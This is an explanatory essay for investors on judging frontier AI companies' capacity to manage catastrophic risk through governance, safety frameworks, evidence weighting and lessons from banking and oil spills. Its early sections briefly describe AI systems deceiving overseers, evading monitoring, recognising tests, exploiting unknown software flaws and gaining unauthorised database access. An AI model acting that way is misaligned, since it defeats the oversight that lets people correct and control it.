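# Judging an AI company's capacity to manage catastrophic risk: what its governance shows and what investors can ask

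## Governance and institutional capacity in a company that builds advanced AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also train large models. Several of these companies say openly that their products could contribute to a disaster. Their arrangements for preventing one include board committees, named safety officers, unusual ownership structures and published safety policies. Outsiders can see much of this, but it is much harder for them to tell whether a company would notice a serious danger in time and act on it.

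Governance is the set of formal arrangements that determine who decides, who oversees and who answers for a company's conduct. The OECD describes corporate governance as a set of relationships between a company's management, board, shareholders and stakeholders. Institutional capacity is a company's demonstrated ability to detect a risk, decide what to do about it and carry out that decision under commercial pressure. Outsiders can find a company's governance in its charter and policies, but evidence of its capacity comes from its conduct, such as running a test early enough or delaying a launch despite the cost.

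Suppose an AI developer's board has a safety committee with a charter and an independent chair, and the committee meets every quarter. The safety team sends its test results to the managers who run the launch, and the committee gets a summary at its next quarterly meeting. The company releases a model in March. In April the committee reads that, in testing, the model gave a novice usable help with a dangerous pathogen. Nobody has broken a rule, but the committee had no chance to affect the release. An investor who had checked for a committee, a charter and a meeting schedule would have found all of them in order.

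Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Staff experts draft it, then the chief executive and a designated officer approve it and decide what follows for development and release. The report and the decision then go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in overseeing the company. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models already pose much the same danger. This order can make it seem that Anthropic's directors hear late, but it does not prove that they do. The company also promises the trust regular briefings on training and test results, and directors can talk to executives outside any written procedure. An outsider cannot tell from the policy how much directors know beforehand.

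Sparse disclosure is also only weak evidence of limited capacity. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers governance in one short paragraph that names no committee or officer, but Google may still have a fast and well-staffed process. Across the industry, though, the record gives little reason to assume that companies do more than they disclose. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a periodic assessment of AI developers, reported a persistent gap between published governance frameworks and actual safety practices.

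### Catastrophic risk, and why outsiders struggle to judge it

A catastrophic risk is the chance that deliberate misuse of an AI system, or loss of control over it, causes mass casualties or comparable loss. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into tiers of danger. In biology and chemistry, a second-tier model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A third-tier model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat on its own once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. For cyberattacks, the top tier includes a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

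Loss of control, which can happen without a human attacker, means that the people responsible for a model can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down, perhaps because it deceives them or evades their monitoring. Some of this is no longer speculation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, points out that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

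Definitions of "catastrophic" risk differ. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss, according to a California State Assembly analysis. OpenAI uses the same dollar figure but counts more than 50 deaths. Anthropic reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and addresses the California threshold in a separate document. A cyberattack by a model that killed 60 hospital patients would meet California's threshold but might fall far short of Anthropic's. Two companies that both say catastrophic risk is low can therefore be referring to very different levels of harm.

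The first difficulty in judging a company from outside is that catastrophes are rare. A company whose work carried a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe every year would still have about a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of safety, and credit analysts and insurers, who rely on loss histories, have little data to use.

The available evidence is technical, and specialists disagree about how to interpret it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the stages of risk management from planning to mitigation and finds a lack of stable scientific consensus. Most AI-specific risk standards predate frontier models and were written with narrower systems in mind. OpenAI treats a one-off test of what a model can do as a lower bound, since better tools and prompting may draw out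 more later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents a chain of claims, including that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) is very unlikely. It then lists ways the argument could fail, including that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, or that their abilities might change suddenly with scale. A patient reader can follow the argument, but checking its premises requires access to the models and the expertise to test them.

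Some of the evidence is also secret. Anthropic allows itself to withhold material from its public reports for legal, commercial, privacy and public-safety reasons, though it commits to disclosing that each redaction exists. Public-safety redactions are the difficult ones, because the details a biologist would need to check a weapons test may also help an attacker.

The size of the risk depends partly on the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a model's usefulness for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developer puts in place and how the developer tests them. It also argues that loss of control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or obliged, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Amodei runs Anthropic and has an obvious interest in the idea that a careful developer can manage the danger. But if the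 argument is even partly right, nobody can assess a model without also assessing its developer.

### Who does what inside the company

Risk decisions pass through several groups, and a weakness in one can undo good work in another. The owners are at the top, but in an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors and otherwise have little say over particular risks. Some frontier developers have changed that arrangement. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. OpenAI has a nonprofit foundation above it, and the foundation's board has a safety and security committee.

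The board of directors appoints the chief executive and oversees the business. Most directors are part-time and depend on executives for information, so the timing of the committee's papers mattered in the imaginary case. Executives run the company and usually decide whether to release a system.

Safety staff design and run the tests for dangerous capabilities, build safeguards and monitor models after release, so they are often the first to learn that something is wrong. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that inform the written justification for accepting a risk. Anthropic promises its staff a channel for reporting breaches of its policy, where they can stay anonymous and choose who receives the report. It also promises its board quarterly updates on these reports.

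Internal audit is a unit within the company that tests whether controls work and reports to the board. While a safety researcher studies whether a model could help someone build a weapon, an internal auditor checks whether the company ran the tests it promised on schedule and whether anyone acted on the results. Anthropic commits to regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy but does not name the unit responsible. It also commits to commissioning an outside review about once a year, which covers whether the company followed its procedures but not the substance of its decisions.

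Outside evaluators are specialist nonprofits, government institutes and firms that test models or criticise a company's reasoning. Anthropic bars reviewers of its risk reports from holding a financial interest in the company. It commits to an external review in two cases: when the trust asks for one, and when a report both covers models past the company's threshold for automating AI research and omits so much that a public reader could not judge the conclusions.

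### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer publicly explains which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its own framework that September.

The basic tool is a threshold set in advance. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each one, so that a model is less likely to pass the critical level unnoticed between two rounds of testing. Staff run "early warning evaluations" before a new model's first general release. If the model reaches an alert threshold, they assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The plan may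 include tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) or filters on dangerous requests. If the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may only set a new alert threshold.

When a model reaches the critical level, the company prepares a safety case, which is a checkable argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and someone decides whether to release the model. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis. When deciding on a release, it may also consider whether other public models are just as capable and have fewer safeguards.

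In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the organisation compared the twelve frameworks then in existence and found nine recurring parts.

| Part of the framework | What the developer sets out | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Measures against theft of the trained model | 11 |
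| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access and on dangerous uses | 12 |
| Halting release | Conditions for stopping deployment | 9 |
| Halting development | Conditions for stopping work on a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Tests designed not to underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often staff test | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight of the policy, inside and outside the company | 12 |
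| Updates | How the company revises the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies promise accountability, but only eight set conditions for halting development, which is among the promises that would restrict them most. The seven in the elicitation row may be the most important figure in the table, because a threshold is useless if weak testing makes a model look safely below it.

The twelve companies with published frameworks are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six more companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had signed the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but had published no framework by late 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A published framework does not necessarily address catastrophic risk. Cohere's framework, for example, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory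 outputs and insecure code.

California law now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, in a provision that METR reproduces. Partly as a result, some companies keep more than one document. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets legal requirements, and it keeps an older Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own approach. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles regulatory duties elsewhere. An investor who reads only the better-known document may miss the one the law requires the company to follow.

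Frameworks also change, sometimes in substance. In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It reasoned that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It now commits to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that it leads its competitors, but says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. METR's count describes the earlier version. Even the fuller frameworks that five large developers issued ahead of legal deadlines in 2026 sometimes lack clear decision authority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Unless that authority is clear, an outsider cannot know whether a committee's view counts.

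### The investors

Public shareholders, who buy their shares on a stock exchange, see what the company files and publishes, and they can vote at its meetings if their shares carry votes. Until recently, they could not buy shares in a company devoted solely to frontier AI. Anthropic became the first such company to go public when it listed in November 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

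Private investors, including venture capital firms, sovereign wealth funds and larger technology companies, put money into a developer before any stock market listing. They can negotiate for documents, meetings with staff or even a board seat, and they usually have the most bargaining power just before they commit the money.

Many people own shares only through a fund or a pension scheme. A fund manager picks the companies, or follows an index, and generally casts the votes. The trustees of a pension scheme choose the manager, and the saver may not know that the scheme holds shares in an AI company. The manager of an index fund cannot simply sell shares in a company because of concerns about its safety practices, so the manager has to rely on questions and votes.

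Other investors hold shares in Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and the other three publish frameworks for their own models. Microsoft also has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic. At each of the four companies, frontier AI is one business among several, and the board also has to oversee advertising, cloud computing or retail. Owning these shares is probably the most common way to invest in frontier AI, and the one in which the developer's own risk decisions are hardest to see.

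Due diligence is the inquiry an investor makes before committing money and repeats while holding the investment. All of these investors tend to start with governance, because charters and policies are the easiest things for a company to hand over. What can an investor learn from them about the company's capacity to manage catastrophic risk, and what should the investor ask to learn the rest?

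## What formal structures can and cannot show

An investor who is reassured to read that a company has a safety committee is inferring capacity from structure. This is sensible up to a point, because a formal structure settles in advance who receives bad news in an emergency and who has the authority to act on it. Without one, an engineer who finds something alarming at midnight has to guess whom to call, and the person who answers may have no power to stop a release.

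Something similar seems to have happened in Alaska after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground on 24 March 1989 and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of crude oil. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, by the sociologist Lee Clarke, draws on ten days of fieldwork there that July. An official close to the case told Clarke that it was as if a pilot had lost an engine and radioed the airline's chief executive to ask what to do.

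Some structures are also hard to change. A US company normally needs a shareholder vote to amend its charter, so executives in a hurry to release a model cannot quietly drop a safeguard in the charter. A policy is easier to revise, as Anthropic's February 2026 changes showed.

Missing or weakened structures can be revealing too. If nobody at a company has the job of deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, the company has probably not thought hard about the decision. Alyeska, a joint firm of the oil companies in Alaska, had the main responsibility for the first response to a spill there. It once had a team that worked only on spill preparation and response, but in the early 1980s it gave the team other primary duties. An outsider who noticed the change would have had good reason to doubt Alyeska's readiness.

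### Structures adopted for appearance

The traditional theory of organisations, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, supports the inference from formal structure to capacity. It holds that complex work needs coordination, that formal rules and offices provide it, and that organisations with them outcompete those without. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, objected that this theory assumes organisations work as their formal structures prescribe. Field researchers had repeatedly found staff breaking rules, managers leaving decisions unimplemented and inspections too vague to control anything.

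Meyer and Rowan's own explanation is that society comes to expect a proper organisation to have certain units, such as a personnel department or a research unit. Setting one up makes an organisation look responsible and modern and helps it attract loans and investment, whether or not the unit improves the work. Safety departments are among their examples of units to which organisations assign a value without being able to measure what they contribute.

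The general rules an organisation adopts fit particular cases badly, and rules from different sources conflict. Strict enforcement would put these problems on record, so managers tend to keep the formal structure for show and let staff work in their own way. The resulting gap between an organisation's formal structure and what its people do is called decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals whom they do not supervise closely, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore information on cure rates. Outsiders such as trustees and accrediting agencies often take credentials at face value, partly because a real inspection would imply that somebody might be incompetent or dishonest.

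Decoupling is most likely where outsiders find the output hard to judge. A car buyer can inspect a car, but few people can show that a school taught a graduate badly. A frontier developer produces both kinds of output. Customers can tell within days whether a new model writes good code, but they cannot observe a catastrophe that the safety team prevented. If Meyer and Rowan are right, structure and practice should match better in product engineering than in safety. This extrapolates from their work on schools and hospitals, but it suggests that an impressive engineering organisation is poor evidence about the same company's safety organisation.

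Meyer and Rowan's paper is theoretical and does not measure how common decoupling is. They propose tests, such as an experiment on whether banks lend more to firms that attach econometric projections to their plans. They do not treat decoupling as fraud, and they take no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall. They suggest that people whom others trust to act in good faith may try harder to make things work.

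*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) examines how countries can reform their administrations for decades and gain so little ability to carry anything out. Part of the explanation is "isomorphic mimicry", in which an organisation copies the outward form of a successful one and gains legitimacy without learning to do the job. In the Solomon Islands, for example, an international mission built a modern courthouse and jail for millions of dollars. Officials used the courthouse twice in its first year, while magistrates visited infrequently and a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

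Mozambique adopted new budget laws and an advanced information system. On an assessment scale designed by donors, it averaged a B for changes in form and a C for putting them into practice. Ministry officials complained that nobody had asked them what system they needed. In India, researchers found in 1996 that 48 per cent of teachers were absent in the rural areas they surveyed. The government then spent heavily on buildings, hiring and training. In 2008 the same researchers found more pupils and better buildings, but their preliminary figure for teacher absence was still 48 per cent.

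The Indian case is the most useful of these for an investor because the researchers measured the same behaviour before and after the reform. Someone who counted only classrooms and training courses would have reported a success. An investor would make the same mistake with an AI company by counting safety staff and published tests without asking whether a test result had ever changed a release.

Pritchett and colleagues also describe "premature load bearing", which happens when a new organisation has to take on complex tasks before it can handle them. A fast-growing developer seems to face this risk. A safety team that coped with two model releases a year may fail to cope with ten, even if its place on the organisation chart stays the same.

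All these cases come from states, which cannot go bankrupt as a company can, and the writers chose them to illustrate a failure. Pritchett and colleagues also give a reason not to read too much into an unfamiliar structure. Dutch schools perform at or slightly above the average for rich countries, even though the Dutch government mostly funds pupils to attend schools of their choice instead of running one large centralised service. If a developer has no board safety committee, investors have reason to ask who does that work, and the answer may be satisfactory.

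### Plans that nobody could carry out

A safety framework is partly a plan for an emergency that has not happened yet, so Clarke's work on disaster plans is more relevant here than studies of schools or ministries. In 1989, at least five official plans covered an oil spill in Prince William Sound. Alyeska's plan was 248 pages long, and perhaps two-thirds of those pages were maps and equipment lists. State regulators had insisted, over the company's objections, that it include a scenario for a very large spill of 200,000 barrels, somewhat smaller than the one that occurred.

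The planners gave that scenario two pages. They assumed seas below five feet, winds of five knots, flawless communication and agencies that all knew their roles. They expected to recover half the oil at sea and to leave only 5 per cent in the environment.

On the night of the spill, Alyeska had unloaded the floating barriers from the only barge available to carry them, and reloading delayed the barge by ten hours. Responders had 4,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, and needed nearly 500,000. By the third day, winds were blowing at 70 miles an hour. Some people involved believed the plan was sound and that a faster response during the first two days, which were calm, could have contained the oil. Clarke doubts this because the slick was probably too big for any equipment then available. Either way, the capacity described in the plan did not exist, and anyone who compared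 the stock of dispersant with the size of the spill in the plan could have seen part of the problem beforehand.

Lee Clarke calls plans like those for oil spills in Alaska "fantasy documents". *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, an essay on BP's 2010 oil spill, describes how the Alaskan planners arrived at their figures. They took assumptions from small spills in fairly enclosed waters, where a clean-up can work, and applied them with little change to a huge spill in the open sea. By Clarke's account, nobody had ever recovered even 20 per cent of the oil from a spill on open water, but regulators approved the plans anyway. Clarke's 1999 book *Mission Improbable* extends the argument to plans for nuclear meltdown and nuclear attack, which had no chance of working but reassured the public and the organisations themselves.

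The people who write a fantasy document may believe in it. When a Coast Guard vice-admiral heard about the Exxon Valdez, he thought it was impossible because "we have the perfect system". An executive's sincerity is therefore weak evidence that a plan would work. Investors can learn more by asking what experience the plan's numbers are based on. For example, an AI company may plan to withdraw a dangerous model within an hour when the only thing it has withdrawn that quickly is a minor feature.

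Clarke studied plans that failed, so this work cannot show what share of emergency plans are fantasies. It also describes people who responded effectively without a formal structure. When neither Exxon nor the state acted to protect the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay, local fishers pooled their money, bought barriers from as far away as Japan and Europe, and saved the bay.

### When an empty structure fills up

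A company may adopt a structure for appearance and later come to use it. Staff hired to write reports start to expect them to be read. Campaigners quote the company's promises back to it, and a chief executive who has publicly praised the safety committee finds it awkward to overrule it.

In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (2012), Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert studied this kind of process in the Equator Principles, a standard banks use to manage social and environmental risk in the large projects they finance. They trace how such a standard moves from formal adoption towards general acceptance, and argue that the stories told by companies and their outside observers help connect policy with practice. Because they studied language, their paper is better evidence that commitments can grow than that any particular bank turned down a bad loan.

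Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that outside demands for accountability and transparency increasingly push organisations to bring their practices into line with their policies. This pressure may be making empty structures harder to maintain. But they also point out that an organisation can follow its policy faithfully and still miss its goal because the policy was the wrong means. A developer could run every test in its framework on schedule, act on every result, and miss the danger because the tests measured the wrong abilities. This problem is worst where cause and effect are hard to see, as they surely are in the control of advanced AI.

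The reply therefore gives an investor a reason to keep watching a new committee, and perhaps to press it for results, but no reason to credit the company now with capacity the committee might develop later.

### How far one fact should move a belief

Formal structure is evidence of capacity, and the standard measure of its strength is the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if the company is capable, divided by the probability of seeing it if the company is not. A ratio of 1 means the evidence does not distinguish the two cases. The further the ratio is above 1, the more the evidence favours capability.

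Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer can manage catastrophic risk. Suppose also that 90 per cent of capable companies have a safety committee, and so do 60 per cent of incapable ones, because a committee is cheap to set up and investors like to see one. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 similar companies are capable, and 270 of those 300 have a committee, as do 420 of the 700 incapable ones. Then 690 companies have a committee, and 270 of them, or about 39 per cent, are capable. Learning that a company has a committee should therefore raise the investor's estimate of the probability that it is capable from 30 to about 39 per cent.

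Now suppose the investor learns instead that the company halted a release over a safety concern, at real cost to itself. If 40 per cent of capable companies and 5 per cent of incapable ones have done this, the ratio is 8. Among the 1,000 companies, 120 capable and 35 incapable ones have halted a release, so the investor's belief that the company is capable rises to about 77 per cent.

| Evidence | Capable companies with it | Incapable companies with it | Likelihood ratio | Belief if present | Belief if absent |
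|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% | 10% |
| Costly release halt | 40% | 5% | 8 | 77% | 21% |

The last column supports the earlier point about missing structures. Finding no committee cuts the belief that a company is capable from 30 to about 10 per cent, which makes it much stronger evidence than finding one. Finding no halt is weaker evidence, because most capable companies in the example have never had to halt anything.

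The same calculation is easier with odds. A 30 per cent belief is odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds, so a release halt changes 3 to 7 into 24 to 7, which is 77 per cent again.

The numbers are made up, and the result depends heavily on them. Evidence is strong only when an incapable company would struggle to produce it, and incapable companies might start to stage halts if halting a release became fashionable. If 20 per cent of them did so instead of 5, the ratio would fall from 8 to 2, and the belief that the company is capable would reach only 46 per cent. Real delays are also hard to interpret, since a company may hold back a model because it is dangerous, unfinished or too expensive to run.

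A feature that every developer shares is nearly useless for comparing them. For example, all twelve frameworks that METR compared include accountability promises. Having a framework is similarly uninformative where the law requires one, although the frameworks' contents may still differ in ways that matter.

Investors can also go wrong by counting one signal several times. Suppose the developer has a safety committee, a charter for it, a named safety officer and a published framework, and that each has a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 5, which would raise the belief from 30 to 68 per cent. This is valid only if, among equally capable companies, having one of these things makes the others no more likely. If the same lawyers set up all four in one month to satisfy a new law, the last three add almost no evidence and the belief should stay near 39 per cent. Press coverage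 can be overcounted in the same way, because ten articles about a halted release may all rest on one company announcement.

### Why a clean record says little

A record free of catastrophes is weak evidence that a company manages the risk well, even if the company cites it in answer to doubts about its formal structures, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose there have been ten company-years without one, which could be one company over ten years or five companies over two. If the yearly risk were 26 per cent, the chance of ten such years would be 0.74 to the power of ten, or about 5 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the record therefore rules out only yearly risks above about 26 per cent, and risks well below that would still be unacceptable.

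The record also does little to distinguish a careful company from a careless one. A company with a yearly risk of 1 per cent has about a 90 per cent chance of ten clean years, compared with about 60 per cent for a company with a yearly risk of 5 per cent. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.5, the same as for the committee. The investor would need about fifty clean company-years to reach the ratio of 8 that a costly halt had in the example.

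Even that overstates the evidence, because the calculation assumes the risk is the same every year. AI models keep gaining abilities, and a year without a catastrophe from a model that could not have helped anyone build a weapon is almost no evidence about the risk from a successor that could.

The oil industry in Alaska went twelve years without a catastrophic spill after the pipeline opened in 1977. Clarke suggests that those years may have created a false sense of security, and describes a habit of mind, the "disqualification heuristic", in which experts dwell on reassuring evidence and filter out the rest. The contrary evidence included several major tanker spills in Alaska in the previous decade, many minor ones, and oil officials' statements to Congress before the pipeline was built that accidents were bound to happen. Smaller failures are more common than catastrophes, so an investor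 can learn from them sooner if the company records them and is willing to discuss them.

### Ranking the evidence

In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, Nora Denzel, the lead independent director of the chipmaker AMD, uses the term "vibe governance" for governance that feels reassuring but is unproven. Such a company has a policy, follows a framework, trains its employees and has bought a tool. Denzel would instead ask who is responsible for the outcome, what controls are in place and what evidence shows that they work.

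Those questions suggest a rough order for the evidence, from weakest to strongest. The order follows from the likelihood ratio, because each step is harder for an incapable company to imitate than the one before.

| Evidence | What an investor might find | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stated policy | A published rule for withholding a dangerous model | Anyone can write one, and competitors have similar rules |
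| Assigned role | A named person or committee with authority to apply the rule | That person may hear too late, or never dare to use the authority |
| Record of use | Dated test results, minutes and decisions | All the cases so far may have been easy |
| Test under pressure | A decision that cost the company money or time, or a realistic drill without warning | The company may mention only the episodes that went well |
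| Independent confirmation | A check of the records and decisions by someone with access and no stake in the answer | The checker may have looked only at paperwork |

The table's order is a judgement, and a bad result can overturn it. One dangerous release that managers pushed through over the safety team's objections should outweigh many written policies. The weaker kinds of evidence are still useful because an investor can use them to decide what to look for further down the table. For example, nobody can check whether a company followed a rule under pressure unless the rule was written down.

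Independent confirmation should count as strong evidence of capacity only when it covers what a company does. Alaska's regulators were independent of Alyeska, but their approval of its plan gave no assurance that the equipment was there. Similarly, an outside reviewer who confirms that an AI company has a policy provides better evidence that the policy exists, but no evidence that the company can manage catastrophic risk. Anthropic's regular outside review of its procedures goes further, but reviewers could still find no problems even if those procedures were missing the danger.

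## What banks, nuclear plants and accident inquiries teach

The percentages in the safety committee example were guesses, because nobody has observed enough AI developers for long enough to measure real ones. Other industries have better data. The 2008 financial crisis hit hundreds of banks at once, and they had described their risk management in public filings for years beforehand, so researchers could compare each bank's stated practices with its losses. Nuclear plants have had far fewer disasters, but US regulators count their emergency shutdowns and other lapses.

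### Risk officers with and without power

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent a bank's risk management was. They read filings going back to 1994 from 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

Four of the index's six parts concern the chief risk officer, the executive in charge of risk across the whole bank. Two record whether the bank has one and whether that person is an executive officer. Two use pay as a measure of power, recording whether the chief risk officer is among the five best-paid executives and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The remaining parts of the index record whether any independent member of the board's risk committee has worked in banking or finance, and whether the committee meets more often than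 the average across banks. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, combines the six parts into one score by giving most weight to those that tend to rise and fall together.

The rival hypothesis, which is close to decoupling, is that banks appoint risk managers only to satisfy supervisors and leave the real power with the traders. If so, the index should have no relation to losses. Ellul and Yerramilli measured losses by "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. For the average bank this was 4.7 per cent.

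Banks that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 (roughly the gap between a middling bank and one ahead of five-sixths of its peers) had tail risk about 11 per cent lower in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score went with tail risk 5 to 13 per cent lower, depending on the statistical model. The average loss on a very bad day would then be 4.1 to 4.4 per cent instead of 4.7. This counts against pure decoupling, but the effect is modest.

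The index also shows that a structure can quickly lose its value as evidence. In 1994, 40 per cent of the banks had a chief risk officer. By 2008 all of them did, so checking for one no longer helped an investor tell the banks apart. Even in 2009, fewer than half had one among their five best-paid executives. In more than two-thirds of the yearly observations across the whole period, no independent member of the risk committee had any background in finance.

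A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks, in which case the officer would reflect the bank's caution rather than cause it. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes any lasting difference in culture. They also predicted each bank's score from the changes that other banks of similar size had made between 1998 and 2000. The link with lower tail risk held in both tests. They still think that both explanations are partly true and very hard to separate.

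They also found that banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian debt crisis had weaker risk management over the following decade, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. High-scoring banks earned better share returns only in the crisis years. In normal years, the share price would have given a board little reason not to cut its risk function.

### Whom the risk officer answers to

A risk officer who reports to the chief executive has to take bad news to the person whose growth plans it threatens. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) tested whether this reporting line mattered. It used basic governance data for 372 US banks and details of reporting lines for 85, mostly larger ones. Between July 2007 and December 2008 the average bank in the full sample lost 38 per cent of its share value.

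Banks whose risk officer reported to the board had returns about 24 percentage points better than otherwise similar banks, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points worse. But only seven of the 85 banks were in the first group and six in the second, so a few lucky or unlucky banks could account for much of the pattern. Based on the published statistics, the true advantage of reporting to the board could be anywhere from about 7 to 41 points, and the disadvantage of reporting to the chief executive could be close to zero.

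Aebi and colleagues found that having a risk officer on the executive board made no detectable difference to a bank's returns. Having a dedicated risk committee also made no detectable difference until they accounted for how often it met. In the detailed sample, having a committee went with returns about 31 points lower, offset by about 5 points for every meeting held in 2006. On those figures, a committee had to meet more than six times a year to go with higher returns than having no committee, and one that met quarterly went with returns roughly 12 points lower. The sample included only about twenty such committees, too few to support a rule for scheduling meetings, but the result fits the suspicion that an idle committee is worth little.

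### Boards that served their shareholders

*The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards, a standard sign of good governance, performed significantly worse in the crisis, cut their lending more, and had been no less risky beforehand. The study compared large banks around the world over the same eighteen months, as Beltratti and Stulz describe in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis* (2012). Aebi and colleagues report that it covered 164 banks and measured governance with the Corporate Governance Quotient, a commercial rating.

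Shareholders' incentives may explain this. Shareholders keep the profits from a gamble that pays off, but if it fails they can lose no more than their stake, and deposit insurers and taxpayers may bear the rest. A board that serves shareholders faithfully may therefore accept more risk than the public would. Stulz (2012) says in a set of slides that there is no theoretical reason to think that better-governed banks take less risk. The US studies contain hints of a link between shareholder influence and risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found higher tail risk at banks where institutional investors owned more of the shares, and Aebi and colleagues found lower returns during the crisis at banks where large shareholders held more.

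The evidence on expertise is mixed. Ellul and Yerramilli treat finance experience on the risk committee as a strength, but in some of Aebi and colleagues' models, banks with more finance veterans on the whole board did worse. Perhaps experienced directors were more comfortable with risks that were common in their industry. A board full of AI researchers might be too comfortable with the risks that AI companies commonly take.

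The gap between what shareholders could lose and what everyone else could lose may be much wider in frontier AI than in banking. If companies were rated higher for giving shareholders more power, a company with an arrangement such as Anthropic's trust, which takes some of that power away, would tend to score lower. Whatever one thinks of the trust, shareholders' reduced power would be a poor reason to call the company less safe.

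### Governance ratings as a forecast

Rating firms sell scores that condense a company's governance into one number or grade. In the 2000s, some of them said their scores could have warned investors about Enron. Daines, Gow and Larcker (2008) tested four of these products in *Rating the Ratings*. They took ratings from the end of 2005, when each product covered between 1,565 and 6,714 US companies, and looked at what happened to those companies afterwards.

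The ratings barely agreed. Five of the six possible pairs had correlations between about −0.01 and 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The sixth had a correlation of 0.48. If the products were all measuring the quality of governance, at least some were measuring it badly.

Daines and colleagues then tried to predict accounting restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. The rating from GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) did best. Of the 1,489 companies with the necessary data, 108 later restated their accounts. The researchers first flagged risky companies with a model based on ordinary characteristics such as size and debt, then added the GMI rating to it.

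| Information used | Companies flagged | Flagged and restated | Flagged but did not restate | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company characteristics | 98 | 11 | 87 | 1.6 |
| Characteristics and GMI rating | 240 | 28 | 212 | 1.7 |

The ratio in the last column is calculated from the counts. With the rating, the model flagged 28 of the 108 companies that restated, or 26 per cent, and 15 per cent of those that did not, which gives a ratio of 1.7. It caught 17 more of the companies that restated than it did without the rating, but mostly because it flagged more companies overall. A flagged company was hardly more likely to restate than one flagged without the rating. About 12 per cent of flagged companies restated, against 7 per cent of the whole group.

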